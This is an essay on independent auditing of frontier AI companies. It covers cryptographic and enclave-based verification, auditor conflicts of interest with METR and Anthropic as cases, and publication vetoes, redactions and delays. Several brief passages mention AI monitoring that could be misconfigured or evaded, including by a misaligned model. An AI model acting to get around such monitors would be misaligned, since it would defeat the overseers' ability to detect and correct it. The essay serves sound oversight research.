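Some techniques let an auditor check a claim without the developer revealing its secrets. One uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads a confidential test, and only the results come out. The chip also produces a signed record of which software it ran. The auditor never holds the model's weights, and the developer can't train a model to pass the test because it never sees the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with Nvidia chips, but only on small systems that were not in regular use.

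The signed statement can show that the agreed test ran on the model the developer loaded, but not that the company uses this model anywhere else or that the test was any good. Its reliability also depends on the chip's security, so the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

Cryptography can help establish which model is in use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The provider can then produce a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify that companies are keeping to limits on the pace of AI development.

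An auditor could use proofs that an answer came from a particular model to connect a test to the public product. If the developer commits to the tested model, later proofs can show that customers are getting answers from that model and not from a cheaper or less safe substitute. The proofs cannot show that the model is safe or what data it was trained on. They cover only the answers that the developer chooses or is required to prove, so they cannot rule out other models running internally. The developer could also change a filter around the model without affecting the proofs.

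The main drawback is the computing overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times. Proving every answer would therefore be impractical, but an auditor needs proofs for only a random sample. At 80 times the ordinary computation, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 8% to the total. If a developer had secretly substituted another model for 1% of its answers, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one answer that the developer could not prove. The auditor would have to choose the sample after the model had answered, and the developer would have to keep the records needed to prove those answers.

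At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues propose a less demanding method, in which the auditor compares statistical patterns in the answers of the tested model and the public one. A clear mismatch suggests that the models differ. A match is weaker evidence than a proof, because a small change in training could alter the behaviour that matters while barely changing the patterns.

An auditor can look for undisclosed models in the same computing records that reveal unlisted test runs. At AAL-3, cryptographic proof of what each training run did would back up these records, and at AAL-4 inspectors would also take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The records cover only processors that the auditor knows about, so an AAL-4 audit would also offer rewards to employees who report hidden ones.

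## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

A developer that decides what an auditor may see usually also chooses the auditor and decides how long the engagement lasts, and it sometimes pays for the audit. The auditor therefore has something to lose by reporting unwelcome findings. Other industries have dealt with this problem for decades. In one case, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effects.

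### How an auditor comes to favour the client

The fee is the most obvious tie between auditor and client. An auditor who offends a client may lose next year's contract, and a reputation for leniency may attract new clients. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence of this from credit ratings. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

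An auditor who takes no money from the developer may still depend on it for access. A nonprofit that studies the most advanced models can't do much of its work if the companies withdraw that access, and its staff know this when they decide how strongly to press a criticism.

Individual assessors can also have conflicts of interest. An assessor who hopes to work for a developer may not want to embarrass it, and one who owns its shares loses money if an unfavorable report lowers their price. A donor who funds the auditor may also own shares in the developer.

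Friendship and a shared outlook can bias an assessor who has nothing to gain. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. People who trained together and hold similar views about AI also tend to find the same arguments convincing, so they may miss the same mistakes. A shared outlook among auditors can also bias them against a developer, if they already believe that its models are dangerous.

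### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state with severe industrial pollution, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The court had included safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But everyone involved told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile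 plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new four-part system for two years. The other 240 kept the old one.

- *Assignment.* The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the cost and usually leave a small profit.
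- *Repeat checks.* Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These colleges never audited factories of this kind themselves.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter received 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

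To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the 240 other factories near the end of the second year, without warning them. They found that 29% of the audit readings there falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. A reading above it would have angered the client, and one far below it might have made the regulator suspicious.

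Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a pollutant as within the limit, a fall of 23 percentage points. Auditors in the old system had understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system removed 50% to 70% of that understatement.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from the new system attracting more honest people.

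A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit, so these factories had the most to lose from an honest report.

### What the experiment couldn't separate

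Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They had some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

The parts probably depended on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no risk of a repeat check could have kept the fee, skipped the measurements and perhaps taken a bribe as well. If the factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old price couldn't have afforded to do the work.

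Higher pay alone is a weak explanation. Taking the measurements cost an auditor who had been skipping them about 26,000 rupees more, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. The auditor would have made more money by continuing to invent the readings, unless the checks made that too risky.

Limiting how long an auditor can serve did not prevent misreporting under Gujarat's old system, which had a three-year limit. A factory that has to change auditors can look for another lenient one.

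The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they didn't test a fund that factories paid into. Pollution readings are also easier to check than AI risk assessments, because a second team can measure the sulphur dioxide from the same chimney and compare the results. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that way. A second team could repeat an AI auditor's benchmark tests, but it couldn't as easily check a conclusion such as "very low risk".

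### Financial auditing after 2002

When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and required the partner leading an audit to hand over to someone else after five years. The act moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors, and can investigate and fine them.

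The company still pays its auditor, and can usually keep the same firm for decades as long as the partner leading the audit changes. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had argued for requiring companies to change audit firms, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

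Evidence on the limits that Congress did adopt is mixed. In 2005, Roberta Romano reviewed about two dozen studies, most of which found no link between consulting fees and worse audits. Studies of changing audit partners also conflict, perhaps because a new partner is less attached to the client but knows less about its business.

The evidence for inspection is better. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those in countries whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries that refused inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the findings from Gujarat.

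Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too, and repeat checks work only if the auditor can't predict which audits will be checked. In 2019 the SEC fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and had then revised their paperwork. Some of the lists came through people KPMG had hired from the board.

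### How METR assessed four companies at once

METR doesn't charge for its assessments, and it says it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute support it, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR still needs the companies' cooperation, and it has been unusually open about how this affected its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026.

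The assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks in February and March. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved what confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve its text, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

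Any company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. A company could therefore have read an unflattering private report and dropped out without the public knowing it had taken part. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, a report written on such terms will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the design, including the option to leave silently. It had also affected smaller judgments. METR was slow to challenge redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor especially relevant to its main conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although readers deciding which company to worry about would have wanted them. METR told readers about redactions only if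 it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR stood by its conclusions despite this, and it deserves credit for the admissions. Leaving out a weak claim is often good editing, but METR was more willing to do so when the claim was unflattering, because it wanted to work with the companies again. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." A small preference for leaving out unflattering claims can add up over a long report, even if each decision is easy to defend.

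### Can METR check Anthropic?

When Amodei proposed METR as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, Gyges replied that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges raised three objections besides Anthropic's ability to end METR's access whenever it liked.

The most serious concern was personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with someone at a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail that test. In that disclosure, METR doesn't say how close the ties are or whether the people assessing a company have them. Gyges suggested that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result, which would answer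 both questions.

Gyges also objected that METR's money was not fully separate from Anthropic's. METR accepts free tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models, which Gyges estimates are worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended RAND to pass the money to METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

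The tokens tie METR to Anthropic more directly than the grant does. METR uses them in its research, and Anthropic can stop providing them. The grant reached METR through two other organisations, so any influence over METR's findings would have had to pass through both. But the donors still have a financial interest in how Anthropic fares.

METR told the press that it had about 35 employees. It has since placed six people, about a sixth of that number, at Anthropic, which has thousands of employees. Those six can examine a few claims closely, but they can't watch the whole company.

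Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

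These criticisms suggest biases in opposite directions. A friend at Anthropic might make an assessor too lenient, while a belief that AI threatens humanity might make the assessor too harsh. The same person may have both biases, and they won't necessarily cancel out. An assessor who fears AI but trusts the people at one company could be too harsh on the industry and too lenient with that company.

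AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to assess their models. This is a good reason to use them, since an outsider with no ties might not have noticed that one setting made Anthropic's monitoring misclassify its agents' activity. But the scarcity of experts only explains the ties and doesn't make them harmless.

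METR's record is a better defence. It published its criticisms of Anthropic's February report in May 2026. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published its doubts about the early warning threshold and disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had redacted. An auditor mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would not have published these statements.

The reviews of Anthropic's reports show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic, but not that it does so as readily as an auditor without ties would. In each one, METR found fault with the argument but accepted that the risk was low. An accurate auditor would write the same if the risk was low, and so would a slightly lenient one if the risk was somewhat higher. A second team with the same access but different ties could help distinguish these cases, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

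In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its work has since become much more like auditing, but it still cannot force a company to give it access.

### Job talks, past employers and rival investors

METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wrote the AEF-1 standard for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the ties around the group's members and identifies a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities backed by oil investors set up the bodies that judged oil companies. Bak-Coleman recognises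 that such ties do not prove any finding wrong, but they can reduce public trust in a finding that is right. METR's own policy includes a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

A few days later, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, looked for gaps in AEF-1 itself. The AEF-1 checklist asks whether assessors "simultaneously" work for the company under assessment or its direct competitors. An assessor who left the company last month, or has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about interests from the previous four years.

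One of the assessors in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman relied on its disclosures. Readers learned about the conflict, but the assessor could still take part. METR's contributors to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, included someone who had recently left OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention this.

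AEF-1 also bars a company from controlling its own evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling that evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's assessors, in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. As OpenAI's competitor, Anthropic could gain from a harsh finding. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

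The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology let experts with ties of this kind to a company join the discussion of a treatment guideline, but not vote on recommendations that affect the company's products or competing ones. METR could similarly keep scarce expertise and avoid most of the conflict of interest by letting an assessor who is discussing a job with Anthropic explain how its systems work, while others grade Anthropic's claims.

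### Which tie each remedy cuts

Developers and evaluators disagree about whether auditors should take money at all. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that companies should pay evaluators fairly, as larger and older industries do, and relies on a conflict-of-interest policy to limit the effects of payment. The evidence from Gujarat supports fair pay, because auditors there who earned less than an audit cost didn't do the audit properly. It gives less support to letting the audited company pay the auditor directly.

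Anthropic has said much the same about its agreement with Accenture. It pays Accenture to evaluate its models, but said that pooled or government money would be better and that neither was available yet (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These ties make Accenture's work a second-party check rather than a third-party audit. Anthropic has since listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, meaning that they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

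| Remedy | Tie it cuts | Tie it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A common fund pays the auditor | The developer's fee, and free computing if the fund buys it | The developer's choice of auditor and control of access |
| An outside body assigns auditors at random | The hope that a lenient report will win repeat work | Friendship, and the developer's control of access |
| The auditor serves a fixed term that the developer can't end | Fear of dismissal during the term | Hope of renewal, unless the term is the last |
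| Assessors may not own shares or take a job with the developer for some years | Personal gain from a favourable report | Donors' shares and past employment |
| An inspector rechecks some audits | The expectation that nobody will notice a slanted report | Errors that the inspector shares with the auditor |

A common fund would help most with auditors that charge fees. It would do less for METR, though it could buy computing for METR at market prices, so that METR would not receive it as a favour from companies. A voluntary fund would leave its largest contributors with influence, because they could threaten to withdraw. To prevent this, developers would need to commit several years of funding in advance, or a law would have to make them pay.

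An evaluator protected from developers may still be open to pressure from politicians if the government funds it. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report informally to one of its offices, raising concerns about the centre's independence. A common fund should therefore have more than one source of money and rules that stop any contributor from choosing the findings.

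Random assignment requires several auditors who can do the same job. SecureBio can't do Goodfire's work, for example, so an outside body would have to make a separate draw for each subject. If only two organisations are qualified in a subject and one has a conflict of interest, only the other can be assigned. Random assignment could begin in subjects with more evaluators, such as safeguard testing, and expand to others as organisations train more people.

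A fixed term would address Gyges's point about dismissal if an outside panel, not the developer, decided whether the auditor had done something serious enough to end it early. The term should be long enough for the auditor to learn the company's systems. In its last months, an auditor hoping for renewal has more reason to please the developer. A single term that the developer can't renew avoids this, but the company then loses an auditor who has spent years learning its systems.

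Banning share ownership places little burden on assessors, since they can own other investments. A long ban on later employment makes recruitment harder because few people can do this work, and many of them would not give up the chance of a job at a leading developer for a nonprofit salary. A shorter ban, with pay during the waiting period, might keep more of them. Even without a ban, an audit organisation can take people off a company's assessment as soon as they begin job talks with that company.

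Inspecting AI auditors would require a different design from Gujarat's, where each auditor filed many readings, so rechecking a fifth of them was a real threat. An auditor who slanted ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI auditor may write only two major reports a year, and a 20% chance of a recheck would leave both unexamined 64% of the time (0.8²). An inspector would therefore have to recheck part of every important audit. The inspector would also need access to the developer's secrets and, as the KPMG case shows, would have to keep the choice of what to recheck confidential.

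The table lists no remedy for evaluators who share the same outlook. Two evaluators can be financially independent of a developer and of each other, and still make the same mistake because they learned the subject from the same people. To reduce that risk, an outside body could pair METR with assessors from another profession, such as security consultants or engineers who inspect hazardous industrial plants. These assessors would know less about AI and might have other commercial ties, but they would be more likely to question assumptions the AI safety community takes for granted.

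## What auditors are allowed to publish

An auditor with no ties to a developer may still be unable to tell the public what it found. Developers share confidential material with auditors under contracts that also limit what the auditors can publish. These limits used to be stricter. METR has disclosed that earlier agreements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to the company for approval.

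### What a developer can suppress

A developer with a publication veto can stop a report from appearing. Anthropic had a veto over the reviews that METR published in May and October 2026 and did not use it, although both were critical. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing that criticism to be published. But METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was low or very low, so the reviews don't show whether Anthropic would have used its veto if METR had judged the risk to be high.

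A right to redact a report is weaker than a right to block it, because the rest of the report still appears. In METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

For its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research has agreed to different terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

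| Agreement | What the developer can suppress | What the auditor can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of May and October 2026 | The whole review | Nothing, in a review that never appears |
| METR's four-company report, May 2026 | Any non-public information about itself; it could also leave the project unannounced | That information is missing, where METR judged it highly relevant |
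| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable; staff statements that nobody has confirmed | How redactions and refused confirmations limit the conclusions |

Apollo's rule restricts the reasons for which OpenAI may redact material, but OpenAI's actual reasons are hard to check. Almost any finding about an unreleased model rests on confidential information, so a company that dislikes a finding can usually also give a legitimate reason to redact it. The rule still helps in clear cases. For example, Apollo could object if OpenAI approved publication of a monitoring system's success rate in one test but called the success rate confidential in another test that went badly.

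Press accounts tend to simplify these terms. When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access in October, Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. EconoTimes stressed that Anthropic could still require the redaction of certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions are correct, and Anthropic says that METR will publish its results and that the redactions it can require are narrow. But METR's next major publication came from work that had begun in August, under terms that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Readers therefore need to know the terms for each report, which METR prints at the top.

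### How a veto distorts the public record

Suppose auditors complete ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and developers block publication of three of those four. The public would see seven reviews, one of them unfavourable, and conclude that 14% of reviews are unfavourable, when the true figure is 40%.

All seven published reviews could be accurate. A reader interested in one company can still learn from a favourable review of it, because that review would have appeared with or without the veto. Readers go wrong when they combine the reviews to judge the industry or the auditor's strictness.

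A veto can also affect a review without being used. An auditor who expects a harsh draft to be blocked may soften it so that at least some of the criticism is published. If the auditor in the example softened two of the three blocked reviews until they read as favourable, the public would see nine reviews with one unfavourable, or 11%. The record would be more misleading even though developers had used the veto once instead of three times, so the number of vetoes is a poor measure of the harm the veto does.

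METR's four-company project let participants leave without public disclosure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left.

### The redactions of November 2026

In November, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

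This reason is plausible for much of what METR saw. According to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic shared measurements from pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data) and from reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. A competitor could learn from the division of computing power which methods Anthropic considers worthwhile, and copy them without repeating the failed experiments.

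The redactions were a serious loss to readers because they covered steps in the argument as well as raw figures. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. That conclusion matters a great deal to anyone forecasting the next year. Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so the public has to take METR's word for both conclusions.

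METR tried to make its redactions less of a problem for readers by including a table of what it could and could not discuss. It says that the table, together with descriptions elsewhere in the text, covers every redaction that was important to its conclusions. This tells readers where information is missing, which ordinary redacted documents often don't do. But readers may still know only that an auditor saw evidence about a subject, and not what the evidence showed.

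Readers therefore have to guess what the redacted evidence shows, and their guesses will depend on whether they already expected rapid acceleration. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR considered much of the redacted evidence ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

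It is also hard to guess whether a self-interested company would have redacted evidence that AI was greatly speeding up its research or left it in. Such evidence might have both worried regulators and attracted investors. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic planned to go public later that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever.

On the same day, METR published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report, under the same terms. METR says the review describes all the redactions important to its conclusions, and the redaction summary has no warning that most of the best evidence is missing. Two reports under the same contract can therefore differ greatly in how much a reader can check.

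Auditors could easily improve their reports by stating which way the missing evidence points. If it was true, METR could have written that the redacted material pointed to more acceleration than the published material did, or that it pointed both ways. A competitor would learn almost nothing from such a sentence. Before the work starts, an auditor could negotiate the right to include it, while the developer doesn't yet know whether it will be favorable.

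A developer can also withhold evidence without redacting it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, METR notes that the report had no specific redactions to comment on. Yet the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey, whose results it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. A developer can therefore avoid scrutiny of its redactions by summarising evidence instead of including it in redacted form. To prevent this, the auditor should review the omission of any evidence the developer relied on but did not publish, whether or not it was redacted.

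### Statements by staff

Under a separate rule in its agreement, Apollo can publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning that the company itself confirms it, or if Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Such a rule is reasonable because an employee may be wrong, may be describing a plan the company dropped, or may be repeating something a colleague said. A company that attests to a statement can't later dismiss it as one person's opinion. Formal answers can also be wrong, like Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure, described earlier, but a company has more reason to check them.

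The disadvantage is that OpenAI can confirm the convenient statements and decline to confirm the others. Suppose employees tell Apollo five reassuring things and five worrying ones, all relevant and true. OpenAI confirms all five reassuring statements and one of the worrying ones, and Apollo proves one more worrying one from documents. Readers then see five reassuring statements and only two worrying ones.

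Apollo's right to report refusals partly corrects this, since readers would also learn that OpenAI had declined four times. How much they could conclude depends on what Apollo can say about each refusal. "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about whether staff switched off a monitor" is much more useful than a bare count. Apollo also plans to publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each would list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

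### Delays

Under OpenAI's November announcement, the company may also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay can be in everyone's interest. If an auditor finds that a setting stops a company's monitoring from working, publishing the flaw before the company fixes it would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. Computer security researchers face the same problem and commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

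Ninety days is a long time for a risk assessment, however. METR finished its work at Anthropic on October 29 and published on November 5. Waiting 90 days would have delayed publication until late January 2027, after the planned share sale and perhaps after the release of another model. The findings would have been just as accurate about October but less useful to anyone deciding what to do.

A company that can delay publication indefinitely can veto a report without admitting it. A contract can prevent this by limiting how long the delay can last and applying it only to passages that would cause harm, so that the rest of the report appears on time. The auditor should also be free to say that a passage is being held back and when it will appear.

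### When silence is informative

Readers can sometimes learn from the absence of a report. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose ten companies each hold an auditor's report with a different score from 1 to 10, where 10 is the safest. Each company can publish its report or withhold it, but can't change it. If readers assume that a withheld report has the average score of 5.5, every company with a 6 or more gains by publishing. The remaining scores average 3, and once readers realise this, the companies with 4 and 5 publish too. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the company with 3 publishes, and then the company with 2. Only the company with the lowest score withholds its report, and readers can infer that score. By this argument, companies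 would reveal almost everything without being forced to.

The argument assumes that readers know the company holds a report, that the company can publish it at little cost, and that readers treat silence with suspicion. For AI audits, the first assumption often fails. Suppose developers release 100 models and auditors review ten of them, with three reviews blocked as in the earlier example. The public then finds no review for 93 models, of which only three had a review blocked. Someone who finds no review of a particular model can put the chance that an unfavourable review was suppressed at about 3%, which gives little reason for suspicion.

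If the auditors had announced all ten reviews in advance, readers would know that three were missing, and in this example all three were unfavourable. Reviews also run late for ordinary reasons. If two favourable reviews were overdue as well, five would be missing, and three of those (60%) would be unfavourable. Readers could still infer much more from a missing review than they could without an announcement. A useful notice, much like the public registration of a medical trial, would name the company and the subject, give an expected date, and commit the auditor to saying so if the review ends early.

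Secrecy about companies' products makes such notices difficult. METR says in a description of its security practices that only the researchers directly involved know which developer has supplied an unreleased model or when the evaluation will take place. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made it. METR also warns its staff that confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information "by exclusion", the same inference that Grossman and Milgrom described. These precautions make sense before a product launch, because an announced review would tell competitors that a model was coming, but they also prevent outsiders from noticing when a review has disappeared.

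Auditors can avoid much of this conflict by announcing reviews of companies instead of models. For example, METR could announce that it will assess four named companies in the spring without revealing anything about a launch. METR tentatively planned another round of its four-company project for late 2026. If it named the participants at the start and no longer let them withdraw silently, a company that left would have to explain why.

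The autumn agreements already give some advance notice. Apollo has publicly promised two reports from a four-month assessment, so readers will notice if one never appears.

The second assumption, that publishing does a developer little harm, is false when a report contains real secrets. The developer might then withhold an excellent audit for fear of helping competitors, and readers who assumed the worst would be judging it unfairly. A redaction right largely removes this reason for withholding a report, because the developer can cut the secrets and still let the conclusion be published. A developer with that right has little legitimate need for a veto as well.

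### Cotra's case for public evidence

Cotra argued in September 2026 that auditors should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, rather than mainly a verdict. An accountant can publish a short opinion because readers know which accounting standards they applied. No such standard exists for the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra argues that the people who would have to write one don't yet share an understanding of how large the risk is, what companies are doing about it, and how well those efforts work.

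For now, Cotra wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists than inspectors, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for many kinds of evidence instead of trying to confirm or refute a company's claims. The public would still have to trust that an organisation such as METR, where Cotra works, was not lying about what it saw, but could study the evidence and disagree with its judgment on difficult questions.

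Cotra expects three benefits from publishing more detail. First, companies could copy one another's safety methods. They now learn about these mainly from public documents, which lack the necessary detail. Sharing the information privately among competitors is difficult for legal and social reasons, and attempts to arrange it have struggled. Second, scientists outside the companies could take part, and they have less to gain from fast development than employees do. Third, the public could judge the auditors' work. If an auditor publishes only its conclusion, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a developer can more easily get away with choosing a friendly auditor.

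This third benefit bears on the worries about METR's independence. A reader who suspects that METR is too close to Anthropic can't check a conclusion for bias when the evidence for it is missing. Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible and offers METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example of what is possible. METR described its methods there but did not publish its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR's assessment of Anthropic fell well short of that standard, though METR did not choose the redactions.

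Even if the evidence were published, the developer would still produce most of the records, and outsiders might misread data from systems they have never used. Auditors can check specific claims even though there is no general standard. METR, for example, didn't need a theory of AI risk to find that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Cotra's argument applies much better to a conclusion such as "very low risk", which depends on judgment at every step.

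### The case for confidentiality

Some evidence would be dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would be useful to someone trying to build one, and a detailed description of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or perhaps a misaligned model, get around it.

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is less familiar but also concerns safety. If competition is pushing companies to develop AI faster than they can make it safe, publishing one company's most productive methods could speed up all the others. This is a serious concern for anyone worried about rapid progress, even if the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially.

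A practical argument for allowing redactions is that developers show auditors more when they can control what is published. If the developer had no right to redact, METR might not have seen the evidence at all. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if there would be no report without them. If readers trust the auditor enough, a verdict from one who saw everything but can publish little may be worth more than a fully documented verdict from one who saw only the public model.

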